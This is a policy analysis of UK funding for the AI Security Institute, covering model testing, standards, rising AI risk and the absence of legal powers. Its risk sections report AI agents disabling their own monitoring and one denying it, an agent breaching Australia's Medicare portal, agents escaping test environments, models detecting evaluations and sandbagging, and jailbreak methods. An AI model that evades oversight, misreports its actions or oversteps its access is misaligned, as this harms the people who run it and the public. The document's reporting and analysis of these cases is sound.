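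OpenAI's contribution also creates a possible conflict of interest, since the institute tests OpenAI's models. The risk seems modest, because the money goes to outside researchers and does not pay for evaluations. Still, if a company withdrew after a critical test report, the institute would find it harder to run the project at its present size. More public money would make the project less dependent on company funding.

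It is unclear whether the £120m will pay for more grants. The AI Security Institute said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. That notice was already up in August, before the Budget. The Treasury mentioned the institute's "testing and research" but not grants.

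### Standards and checking developers' claims

A technical standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, so that organisations do it the same way and outsiders can check whether they have. For AI developers, a standard might cover how to record safety tests or protect a model from theft. The institute has not yet produced a standard of this kind.

In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, the Prime Minister committed the UK to working towards standards for the most capable AI systems. On 12 October Narayan said the AI Security Institute would take "a significant role" in this, and the institute published its first thoughts the same day in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argued that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. The institute was especially concerned about risks that arise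 while a company is still developing a model, for which tests just before release would come too late.

The institute plans to work with companies and other governments' technical bodies to develop best practice that could "later inform formal technical standards". It said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Twelve days later, the Treasury made a stronger claim, that the institute would develop standards "to ensure risks are mitigated". Voluntary standards can help companies that want to reduce risk but can't ensure that any company does so, which makes the institute's description more accurate until a standard becomes compulsory.

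The institute has made more progress on how to test models. It belongs to a network of ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods matter because two institutes can test the same model and get different results, for instance if one lets it use more tokens.

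Software may have done as much as guidance to make testing methods more consistent. The institute released its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to use in 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. They think it could become the industry standard if it has lasting government support. In June 2026 the institute also released parts of the other software behind its evaluations. Releasing software is a cheap way to influence how others test, although somebody has to maintain the code for as long as others rely on it.

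Researchers in the related field of verification look for ways to check what developers say about their systems. A company might say that it tested a model in a certain way before release, or trained it under certain limits. Outsiders usually have to take its word, partly because the evidence would expose trade secrets. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office called verification an important part of reducing serious AI risks and promised details of support "in the coming months".

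That promise came twelve days before the Treasury announced the £120m, and the announcement did not mention verification. Ministers could pay for it from the institute's new money, from another budget, or through a different body. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to take on a long-term research programme in verification or in ways to identify and trace AI agents, and suggest a partnership with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

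### What the government has promised and what might grow

The institute has described unfinished or planned work that fits the Treasury's three purposes, but neither it nor the Treasury has linked any of this work to the £120m.

| Area | What the institute does now | What could expand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Evaluates models before and after release; runs custom cyber ranges | Harder ranges, safer test environments, frontier models from other companies on Zero Energy |
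| Research | In-house studies; grants with outside funders | More academic grants, which the institute said it expected to offer |
| Standards | Early work on best practice for developers; shared guidance on testing | Formal standards |
| Verification | No named programme in the October announcements | Government support, with details still to come |

The strongest case is for spending the money on testing. The Treasury mentioned testing twice in one sentence, and the institute can now no longer use its hardest cyber range to tell the best models apart. The institute has also said it expects to test other companies' frontier models, which would cost little on an existing range.

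The £120m is less likely to pay for the institute's work on incidents involving AI agents, because the new National Agentic Security Unit has its own £40m for such incidents.

Grants are more contentious. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the institute against becoming a research funder because it could overstretch its technical staff. They would rather it helped British testing firms become trusted suppliers, though they accept that ministers would first have to widen its remit. The warning has some force, since the Alignment Project takes up scientists' time through mentoring. But grants let the institute pay for research without recruiting everyone who does it, and a grant is easier to end on a fixed date than a permanent job. If the £120m turns out to be temporary, spending a substantial share on grants would make sense, provided the institute keeps enough staff free to build the next range.

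## Whether AI risks are rising as the Budget says

The government is spending more on AI security because it thinks the risks grow as AI improves and spreads. The Cabinet Office gave this reason on 12 October, 16 days before the Budget, when it announced new measures "as AI becomes more capable and used more widely". According to Koopman, the Treasury warned on Budget day that AI posed risks to online safety and national security.

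The October wording is fairly cautious. The Cabinet Office wrote of "potential risks and opportunities" and did not estimate how likely any harm was or how quickly the danger was growing. Narayan's warning that day was mainly about severity, which could increase even if failures became rarer. He said that as AI systems become more powerful and act more on their own, failures and malicious use could have far more serious consequences.

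Total harm from AI depends on how much people use it, how often something goes wrong, and how much damage that does each time. More capable models mainly increase the damage done each time, because an attacker using one, or a malfunctioning agent built on one, can do more. Wider use creates more occasions for something to go wrong. The government's sentence leaves out the safeguards built into models and the defences of the people and networks that AI might harm. If those improve fast enough, risk can fall even as AI becomes more capable and more widely used.

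### What AI can do

The evidence on capability is the strongest. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* summarises the institute's December 2025 trends report. Models completed under 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, when one model also finished an expert-level task for the first time. A year later, two OpenAI models got through the institute's hardened Zero Energy network in every completed run.

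A high test score doesn't mean anyone has been harmed. The trends report's findings on biology and chemistry bear a little more directly on real danger, because some of them concern what people can do with a model's help. Models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, and they also helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously beyond them. The second result matters more for misuse, because a lack of skill used to stop would-be attackers who had no training.

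At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister about how fast AI capabilities were growing. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The process could end in recursive self-improvement, where AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement, though they called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. They believed that AI's abilities might outgrow people's means of overseeing and controlling it if nothing changed, but said they were highly uncertain about that too.

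Burnham read both passages to a committee of MPs on 30 November. One of the MPs, Byrne (2026), published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham went further than the passages, saying that the prospect of recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The next day IT Pro ran a report by Woollacott (2026), *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though the word "soon" appears in neither passage.

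The directors' case rests partly on figures from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, lists several of them:

| Measure | Early 2026 | By the letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent work that an average OpenAI researcher directs per working day | Half an eight-hour day | Almost six eight-hour days |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads, with people supervising | Under 1% | 26% |

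OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their several-hour research tasks without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model the company has rated "High" for AI self-improvement.

These figures measure activity more than progress. OpenAI's researchers direct about twelve times as much agent work as they did at the start of the year, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates from internal company data that models are improving about twice as fast as before. Much of the extra work presumably goes into failed attempts or tasks that weren't holding up the research. The companies also chose what to count, and they have an interest in seeming far ahead.

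Even so, a doubling would be serious. If a safeguard takes a year to develop, the models it has to contain would improve as much in that year as they used to in two.

The directors run the body that is getting the £120m, so they have a motive to describe the risks as growing. This is less of a concern because the money was already in the Budget a month before they wrote, they stated their uncertainty twice, and their institute had published good news about safeguards a year earlier. Since the letter came after the Budget, it can't have been among the government's reasons in October and can only support the decision afterwards.

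### How widely people use it

There is less evidence on how AI is being used. Koopman reports that businesses and public services are increasingly deploying AI systems that can act on their own, but gives no figure for the UK. Some of the clearest figures again come from within AI companies. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, far too many for people to check directly.

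Some agents have already gone beyond what their operators wanted. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later the company described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

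In the most prominent case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

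These cases show that agents sometimes act outside their instructions on real systems, which until recently was mostly a theoretical worry. They are weak evidence that agents misbehave more often than they used to. Measuring a change in frequency would require the number of hours agents ran and a consistent definition of misbehaviour.

Wider use can still raise the total number of incidents even if each agent becomes more reliable. If a company ran agents for twelve times as many hours as before, and they misbehaved a quarter as often per hour, it would have three times as many incidents. To keep the number steady, safeguards would have to cut the hourly rate to a twelfth. The twelvefold rise is borrowed from OpenAI's figure, but the fall to a quarter is hypothetical.

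The government wants this growth in use. On Budget day the Treasury cited estimates by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth over the next decade. That would leave productivity roughly 4% to 14% higher after ten years than otherwise. These gains would be large by recent British standards, and a government that expects them has good reason not to slow adoption.

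In its October announcement, HM Treasury also said that the gains "will only be realised" if infrastructure, public services and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats. It expected the package to encourage adoption by giving investors and innovators confidence. "Only" is too strong, because many firms adopt AI without waiting for better national defences. But a serious attack or accident could make companies and the public more reluctant to use AI, so it is plausible that the gains depend partly on withstanding these threats.

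If the package works as the Treasury hopes, it will both strengthen defences and increase the use of AI, so the net effect on risk could go either way. More use brings some danger, but some of that use is defensive, such as the pilots that used frontier AI to find more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

The trends report contains the best evidence that protection can improve. The institute's red-teamers, staff who try to defeat a model's safeguards, timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak. CIR Magazine reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. An increase that large is enough to discourage a casual user.

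It would do less to stop a determined group. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can easily spare several hours of skilled work, and once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the company blocks it. The institute's staff could still bypass every system they had tested, and the level of protection varied between companies. Two months after the trends report, the institute published its automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, so hours of human effort may no longer be a good measure of a model's safety.

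The trends report was also about one kind of safeguard, which stops people from misusing a model. It's harder to protect against a model that acts against its operators' wishes. By late 2026 the institute was less encouraging about safety methods in general. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes its view that current methods have "significant limitations", and the institute added that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. The two findings are compatible, since safeguards can improve from one model to the next and still fall behind what the models can do.

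METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) is the best evidence that the present danger is limited. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, where a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR's review still supports a narrower version of the government's claim, that this particular risk is low but increasing. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. If METR is right, the risk will rise as models improve, unless something else keeps it low.

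METR was also unsure of its own conclusion. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing unpublished examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. In the committee on 30 November, Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe, probably referring to this review.

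The review covers one company and one kind of risk, as of July. It provides little evidence about criminals who use AI to break into networks, which they can do without a misaligned model. Burnham's new figure was for this kind of harm.

### More reports, or more harm

Burnham told the MPs that public bodies and private companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence of AI assistance in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, according to The Straits Times.

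If November's total exceeded the previous six months combined, it was more than six times their monthly average. That is a large rise, but Burnham did not give the numbers behind it. If the average was two reports a month, November had at least 13, which could be the work of a single gang. An average of 200 would mean more than 1,200 reports in November and would suggest a change across the whole economy.

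It is also unclear what counts as "AI-assisted", which could cover both a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the grammar in a fraudulent email and an agent that carried out a whole intrusion. Victims rarely see how an attacker worked, so investigators have to infer the use of AI from clues such as the speed of the attack or the style of the code. If investigators had recently learned to recognise those clues, they would report more AI-assisted attacks even if attackers had changed nothing.

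Greater attention could have a similar effect. Ministers warned about AI threats throughout October, and the PHP2Shell flaws had just taken government websites offline across Europe. An organisation attacked in November was probably more likely than one attacked in May to ask whether AI had played a part, and to tell the authorities.

These explanations probably account for some of the rise, but are unlikely to account for all of it. Burnham said that cyber-attacks in general were increasing, and better recognition of AI would not by itself add to that total. The institute's tests also show that newer models can do much more of an attacker's work. AI-assisted attacks therefore probably did increase in November, by an unknown amount that may be well below sixfold. One month is also a short period from which to infer a trend.

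More attacks do not necessarily mean more harm, since a hundred failed attacks may do less damage than one that shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. Monthly figures for successful attacks, their cost to victims and how long services were down, all counted in the same way, would help show whether harm is growing. Burnham gave the committee none of these figures.

Counts of flaws are even easier to misread. When officials use AI to find 500 unknown flaws in public systems, the number of known flaws goes up, but the flaws were already there. Finding them lowers the risk if officials fix them before an attacker finds them. It also shows that the risk was higher than anyone had realised, but it isn't evidence that the risk has increased.

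OpenAI's 19 published cases may also reflect its openness as much as its agents' behaviour, because a company that investigates its agents carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. But the breach of the Medicare portal, a government system, went unreported to the Australian government for about three months, so less conspicuous breaches may never come to light.

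Britain's count of recorded AI incidents is likely to rise for good reasons too. If the Cabinet Office goes ahead with near-miss reporting, the count should jump in the first year. A low number would be more worrying, since it would suggest that people were not reporting. Ministers would need to explain this in advance, or the jump will look like a crisis.

### What testing can change

The evidence so far supports the government's claim that AI risks are rising. Capabilities have clearly grown, use seems to be growing, and safeguards have improved but are still unreliable. This doesn't by itself show that the institute should get more money. Other spending might reduce the risks more, since a test reduces risk only when someone acts differently because of the result.

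| Risk | What a test can show | Who can reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People get round a model's safeguards | Which inputs defeat them | The company, by fixing them before release |
| A closed model is good at hacking | What kind of network it can break into | The company, by limiting access, and defenders, by securing networks |
| A downloadable model is good at hacking | How far it trails the closed models | Mostly defenders, since nobody can recall the model |
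| An agent acts outside its task | Whether it does so under test conditions | The company and whoever runs the agent |
| AI builds its successors inside a company | Little, if testers see only the finished model | The company, with outside checks during development |

Weak safeguards are the risk the institute can do most to reduce. Its red-teamers find ways around a model's safeguards, and the company fixes them, making the model safer for the public. Jailbreaks now take longer to find, which is consistent with this work having helped. But companies also have their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and nobody has shown how much they would have improved them without the institute.

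Hacking ability is different because it is hard to remove without making the model worse at legitimate programming and security work. Testers can tell a company how dangerous the ability is and tell defenders what to expect, but reducing the risk then depends on decisions about who may use the model, or on thousands of organisations fixing their own networks. The £130m for the vulnerability centre and the cyber shield is a more direct way to prevent cyber-attacks this winter than the institute's £120m.

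Warnings are still useful, particularly for downloadable models, because these lag behind closed ones and so give defenders a few months to prepare. Without the tests, defenders would have to rely on the developers' marketing or wait for the first attacks.

Tests of how a model behaves are less dependable than tests of what it can do. The *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, argues that models have become so good at recognising when they are being watched that evaluators are losing the ability to see how they would act unobserved. The researcher expects that models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not, and thinks future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave without human constraints.

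That last prediction is probably too pessimistic, because researchers can also study a model's internal workings and examine what agents did during ordinary use, as OpenAI did with its published cases. But the basic problem is real, and it affects tests of behaviour much more than tests of capability. A model may behave well only because it has detected the test, but if it breaks into a network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test. Sandbagging, where a model hides an ability, can make it look less capable than it is, but a model cannot fake a successful attack on a secure range.

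The institute's results are therefore more trustworthy when they are alarming than when they are reassuring. More money for testing will produce more warnings that ministers can rely on, but it may not produce much evidence that a model is safe. That is a poor reason to test less, but it would be a problem if officials became less cautious whenever a test found nothing alarming.

Testing also brings some risk. The post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, on the OECD's AI policy site, says that recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments have intensified the debate about AI risks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* likewise links the growing concern to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. The institute has also had an incident of this kind. Testing more models in realistic conditions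 would raise this risk unless containment improves.

The biggest mismatch concerns the danger that de Zoete and Burnikell stressed to the Prime Minister, that of companies using AI to build better AI. Much of this risk arises inside the company, before a pre-release evaluation begins. To reduce it, outsiders would need to see how companies use their models internally and how well they monitor them. That is much closer to METR's review of Anthropic than to testing a model on a cyber range. Burnham included this kind of independent verification in the principles he put to the committee, but the Treasury's sentence on the £120m does not mention it.

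On the Treasury's figures, the institute would not have to achieve much to justify the money. The UK economy is worth roughly £3tn a year, so even the lower OECD estimate of 0.4 percentage points is worth about £12bn in the first year, and £120m is 1% of that. The institute could easily cover its cost by preventing one expensive incident, or one loss of public confidence that held back adoption, but nobody has shown that it has done so. Its published results are mostly measurements of models. A record of which findings led a company to change a model or delay a release would give ministers better evidence for the 2027 spending review.

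## Whether funding without legal powers is enough

The £120m will let the AI Security Institute test more models and study them in more depth. It will not require companies to hand over a model, report an accident or fix a fault that the institute has found. That would take an Act of Parliament, and the government has not proposed one. How much this matters depends mainly on how well companies cooperate voluntarily.

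### The government's case for cooperation

Ministers have given much the same answer on legal powers for over a year. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, meaning powers set by an Act of Parliament. Feryal Clark, then a junior technology minister, made no commitment and replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to *AI Security Institute* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Baroness Lloyd, who speaks for the government in the Lords, gave the same answer that October when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, according to the same website.

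Under this approach, a bank that uses AI to decide on loans answers to the financial regulator, and a hospital that uses it to read scans answers to health regulators. Both might use the same model, but each regulator looks at how the organisation uses it.

The institute's role is to find out what the underlying models can do, and ministers think it does this best when companies give it access voluntarily. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister said that close collaboration with AI companies had allowed the institute to test more than 30 models. The minister called this "the best way to proceed" and said companies had used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

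There is a good practical argument for relying on voluntary cooperation. A company that trusts the testers may give them an unfinished model with its safeguards off, and its engineers may help explain strange results. A legal order would get the institute the model, but might not get it the engineers' help.

Ministers also doubt that legislation can keep up with AI. Narayan told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that "static forms of regulation" might not suit where the technology was going. The government planned to build expertise inside the state first, largely through the institute, and then regulate quickly where things went wrong.

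In the October speech, Narayan cited the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan argued that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. But the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and the institute has none, so the precedent supports the government's critics at least as well.

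Ministers say they will legislate "wherever necessary", and they have done so for some harms. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government powers over previously unregulated chatbots, according to the debates site Westminster Brief.

The government's main law on AI security is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had still not been passed at the end of November. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Bill would set tougher security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and for data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would face larger fines for failing to meet the rules.

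The Bill would make Britain harder to attack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. But none of the listed duties would require a developer to submit a model for testing or to report that its agent had escaped from a test.

In a Lords debate on 8 January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled. The same peer praised the institute as a safety check that did not stunt innovation, so was not hostile to the government's general approach.

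### What the Commons committee wants

Three weeks after the Budget, the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published their own assessment in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, as does its chair, Liam Byrne.

The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable", credited voluntary cooperation and skilled staff for making it possible, and wanted the government to protect and strengthen both. They also said that the UK must keep paying for expertise at the frontier of AI. But they objected that voluntary cooperation comes with no guarantees. A company can withhold a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or go ahead with a launch when its own safety assessment is more favourable than the institute's.

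The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each. More money for the institute would do little to close most of these gaps.

| Gap the committee identified | Could more money for the institute close it? |
| --- | --- |
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | Partly. Research can inform the choice, but ministers and Parliament have to make it |
| No statutory powers for access to models | No |
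| No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, where companies agree to it |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | No, beyond advice on good practice |
| No duty to produce safety evidence before release | No |
| No mandatory incident reporting | No |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Partly, if developers share the model first |
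| Inadequate liability and redress | No |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No |

The committee lists access to models and the power to stop them separately, and a government could accept one without the other. A right of access alone would let the state examine a dangerous model but not stop the company from releasing it. If ministers only had the power to halt deployment, they might not know when to use it.

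The committee is less definite about who should hold these powers. In its summary, it does not name a new regulator, but it states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society should accept. This wording suggests that the committee wants the institute to supply evidence and somebody else to make the decisions.

It also calls for a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Unlike a list of banned features, such a duty would not require Parliament to foresee each danger, because developers would have to look for dangers themselves and answer for the ones they missed. Its weakness is that a court or regulator may be able to judge a developer's efforts only after the harm has happened.

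The committee accepts that British law has limited reach. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, and many Chinese developers release models that anyone can download. Once a model is public, a power to access it is pointless and a power to halt its deployment comes too late. The committee therefore treats irreversible releases as a separate gap and is also gathering evidence on a global convention.

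### Powers for the institute itself

Some parliamentarians would expand the institute's role instead of creating a separate regulator. Hansard records one peer arguing in the Lords on 16 June 2026 that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient at this level of capability". The peer wanted legislation to let the institute delay or prevent the launch of dangerous frontier models in the UK. Another asked for the institute to draw up red lines for AI systems and for ministers to put them in the promised AI Bill.

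The best reason to give legal powers to the institute rather than a new regulator is that it already has the staff. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, so a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group, quite possibly from the institute, and might need years to become competent. The institute's staff are also well placed to judge whether a company has fixed a weakness they found.

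Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* is more about where the law should apply than which body should enforce it. Ritchie notes that companies have already agreed to test models before deployment, manage the risks and tell governments how they have done so, and proposes enforcing these promises through a single regulator for the models themselves. This could reduce the overall burden, because one regulator would examine a model's design once and the businesses that use the model would have less to check.

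Regulating AI models directly is a good answer to the claim that regulation must slow adoption. Rules at the point of use may require a small company that buys an AI service to vouch for a model it can't inspect. A rule for models would put that work on a handful of large developers.

Other parliamentarians want to go much further. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A ban would make testing and access more important, because someone would have to detect when a company was about to break it.

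All of these proposals would have limited force against foreign companies, because a British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in the UK but not from building it or selling it elsewhere. The company might launch late in Britain or not at all, and British businesses would lose out while criminals found other ways to get the model. Still, developers presumably want British customers, so the threat of losing them would give the regulator some influence.

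### Harms outside the institute's remit

When Kyle renamed the institute, he told Parliament that his department would deal with bias and discrimination elsewhere, through a competition for ways to make AI fairer and work on AI assurance (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The £120m therefore goes to a body that does not cover many of the harms people already suffer from AI.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, describes several harms from AI. People use AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. AI systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent. The people affected often don't know that AI was involved.

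The committee of MPs and peers acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on some risks, especially to national security, and did not criticise the institute. It criticised the law on the other risks as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. Developers can also pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and those organisations often have less money and are less able to spot the risk.

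If this is right, it weakens the government's argument for regulating at the point of use, because prisons, workplaces and police cameras are points of use. Ministers can't easily cite existing regulators as the reason to leave frontier models alone if those regulators also leave gaps in the cases they are supposed to cover. In a Lords debate in June 2026, a peer quoted a similar verdict from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society and had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

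People who hold this view could reasonably ask why the state will spend £120m on dangers of uncertain likelihood while someone who loses a job to a faulty algorithm may have no remedy. That doesn't mean the AI Security Institute should take on these harms. Its staff are good at breaking into networks and defeating safeguards, but assessing a prison's profiling tool requires people who understand prisons, statistics and equality law. Someone would also need the authority to make the prison stop using it. If its remit were widened without new powers, the institute could report more problems but couldn't make anyone fix them.

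### Whether voluntary access works

Doubts about the institute's access to models predate the present government. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute. By May 2024 a Commons committee was worried that the institute could not get access to some of them. According to Wired-Gov, a site that carries official announcements, the committee called on the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before release, and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

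Ministers have not published such a list. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities, but said the institute would publish results where it could.

Access has still improved since 2024, at least at the leading companies. Ministers told the Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Despite the 17-day lapse that autumn, companies give the institute important models early, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

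The figure of more than 30 models is harder to interpret, because ministers did not say how many models the institute had asked for. If it asked for 32, it tested almost all of them, but if it asked for 90, it missed about two thirds. The figure may also include models that the institute tested after release or that anyone could download, which would be weak evidence that companies are willing to cooperate.

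Companies also differ in how seriously they take safety. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, credited OpenAI for its range of outside testing. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The grades cover much more than whether companies give the institute access, but they suggest a weakness in any voluntary system. The companies most willing to let testers in are probably those that already take the most care, so the institute may know least about the models that most need testing.

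### When the institute finds a problem

Early access to a model is only useful if the findings change something. The Lords exchange of June 2026 is the best public example of findings that may not have. The peer who called for statutory powers said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before the launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, but neither confirmed nor disputed the rest. The government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves.

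The US government then gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off users who were not American, according to another peer. By the time of the debate, the models were unavailable everywhere. A third peer understood that the government had acted because of security flaws and had used existing laws. British officials had tested the models in advance but could only give advice, while American officials could order the company to act.

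The exchange doesn't establish whether Anthropic was reckless, because it's still unclear how serious the weakness was, how much skill it took to exploit, and whether Anthropic fixed any of it first. The institute has so far got past every system's safeguards, so a rule against releasing any model with a known weakness would stop every launch. A power to halt releases would therefore need an agreed threshold. Without one, officials would have to decide case by case how much danger was too much, with a company's launch date approaching.

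### The evidence from companies and former staff

On the afternoon of 13 October 2026, Byrne's committee heard first from four researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist. Policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta followed, and De Zoete appeared last, with two senior civil servants (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

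A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks, and that an Anthropic employee had put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5% (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). The 5% is one person's estimate, reported to Parliament second-hand. People who resign over safety are also likely to be more worried than those who stay. Their testimony is relevant to whether companies should judge their own risks, but it is weak evidence of how often companies give the institute access.

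Before the session, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It planned to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model was powerful enough to need independent testing, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what stops competition from producing a race to the bottom.

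In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), published the next day, Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed. He added that senior officials had admitted the government had still not decided how or when to act. Byrne had reason to make the problem sound urgent because he was announcing a new inquiry, but the officials' admission still matters. The government announced the £120m eleven days later, so it committed the money before deciding what law, if any, should accompany it.

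If the companies do disagree about the rules, it is hard for a voluntary system to go beyond what the most reluctant of them will accept. A developer that delays a launch to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some people in the companies seem to recognise this. According to Byrne's transcript of the 30 November hearing, Burnham told MPs that people in the AI labs had said intervention was needed and were worried about the lack of guardrails. A law that applied to every developer would put a careful company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone would.

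On 4 September, before the October session, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ministers about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, she asked what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Australian government's three-month wait to hear about the Medicare breach suggests that voluntary commitments are not sufficient for incident reporting, even if they work fairly well for access.

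### Whether a tester can also enforce

Britain separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch works out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides who may fly. Pilots can speak more openly to investigators who can't take away their licences. In medicine, a single regulator both assesses the evidence on a new drug and decides whether to allow it, but the manufacturer has to run the trials and show that the drug is safe enough.

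The institute's present work resembles accident investigation because it depends on engineers being frank about unfinished systems. If a bad test result could block a product worth billions of pounds, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every answer its engineers gave. The company might hand over only what the law required and dispute the test methods. The institute would then need its own lawyers and would spend some of the £120m arguing about evidence.

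Legal powers would damage the institute's relationship with AI companies, but mainly if they included the power to stop a release. A legal right to see models would do less damage. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and those that refuse would have to give testers access. Mandatory incident reporting would have a similar effect. Parliament could create both and leave the decision to halt a release to ministers or a separate regulator, an arrangement the business committee seems to favour, judging by its wording.

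The present arrangement may make the institute less candid. In the June exchange, the Lords minister said approvingly that developers respected the institute, adding "That is why it has early access", and later spoke of its "great relationships" with them. But if access depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, the institute has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Staff might soften a report or agree not to publish it, and no outsider would know.

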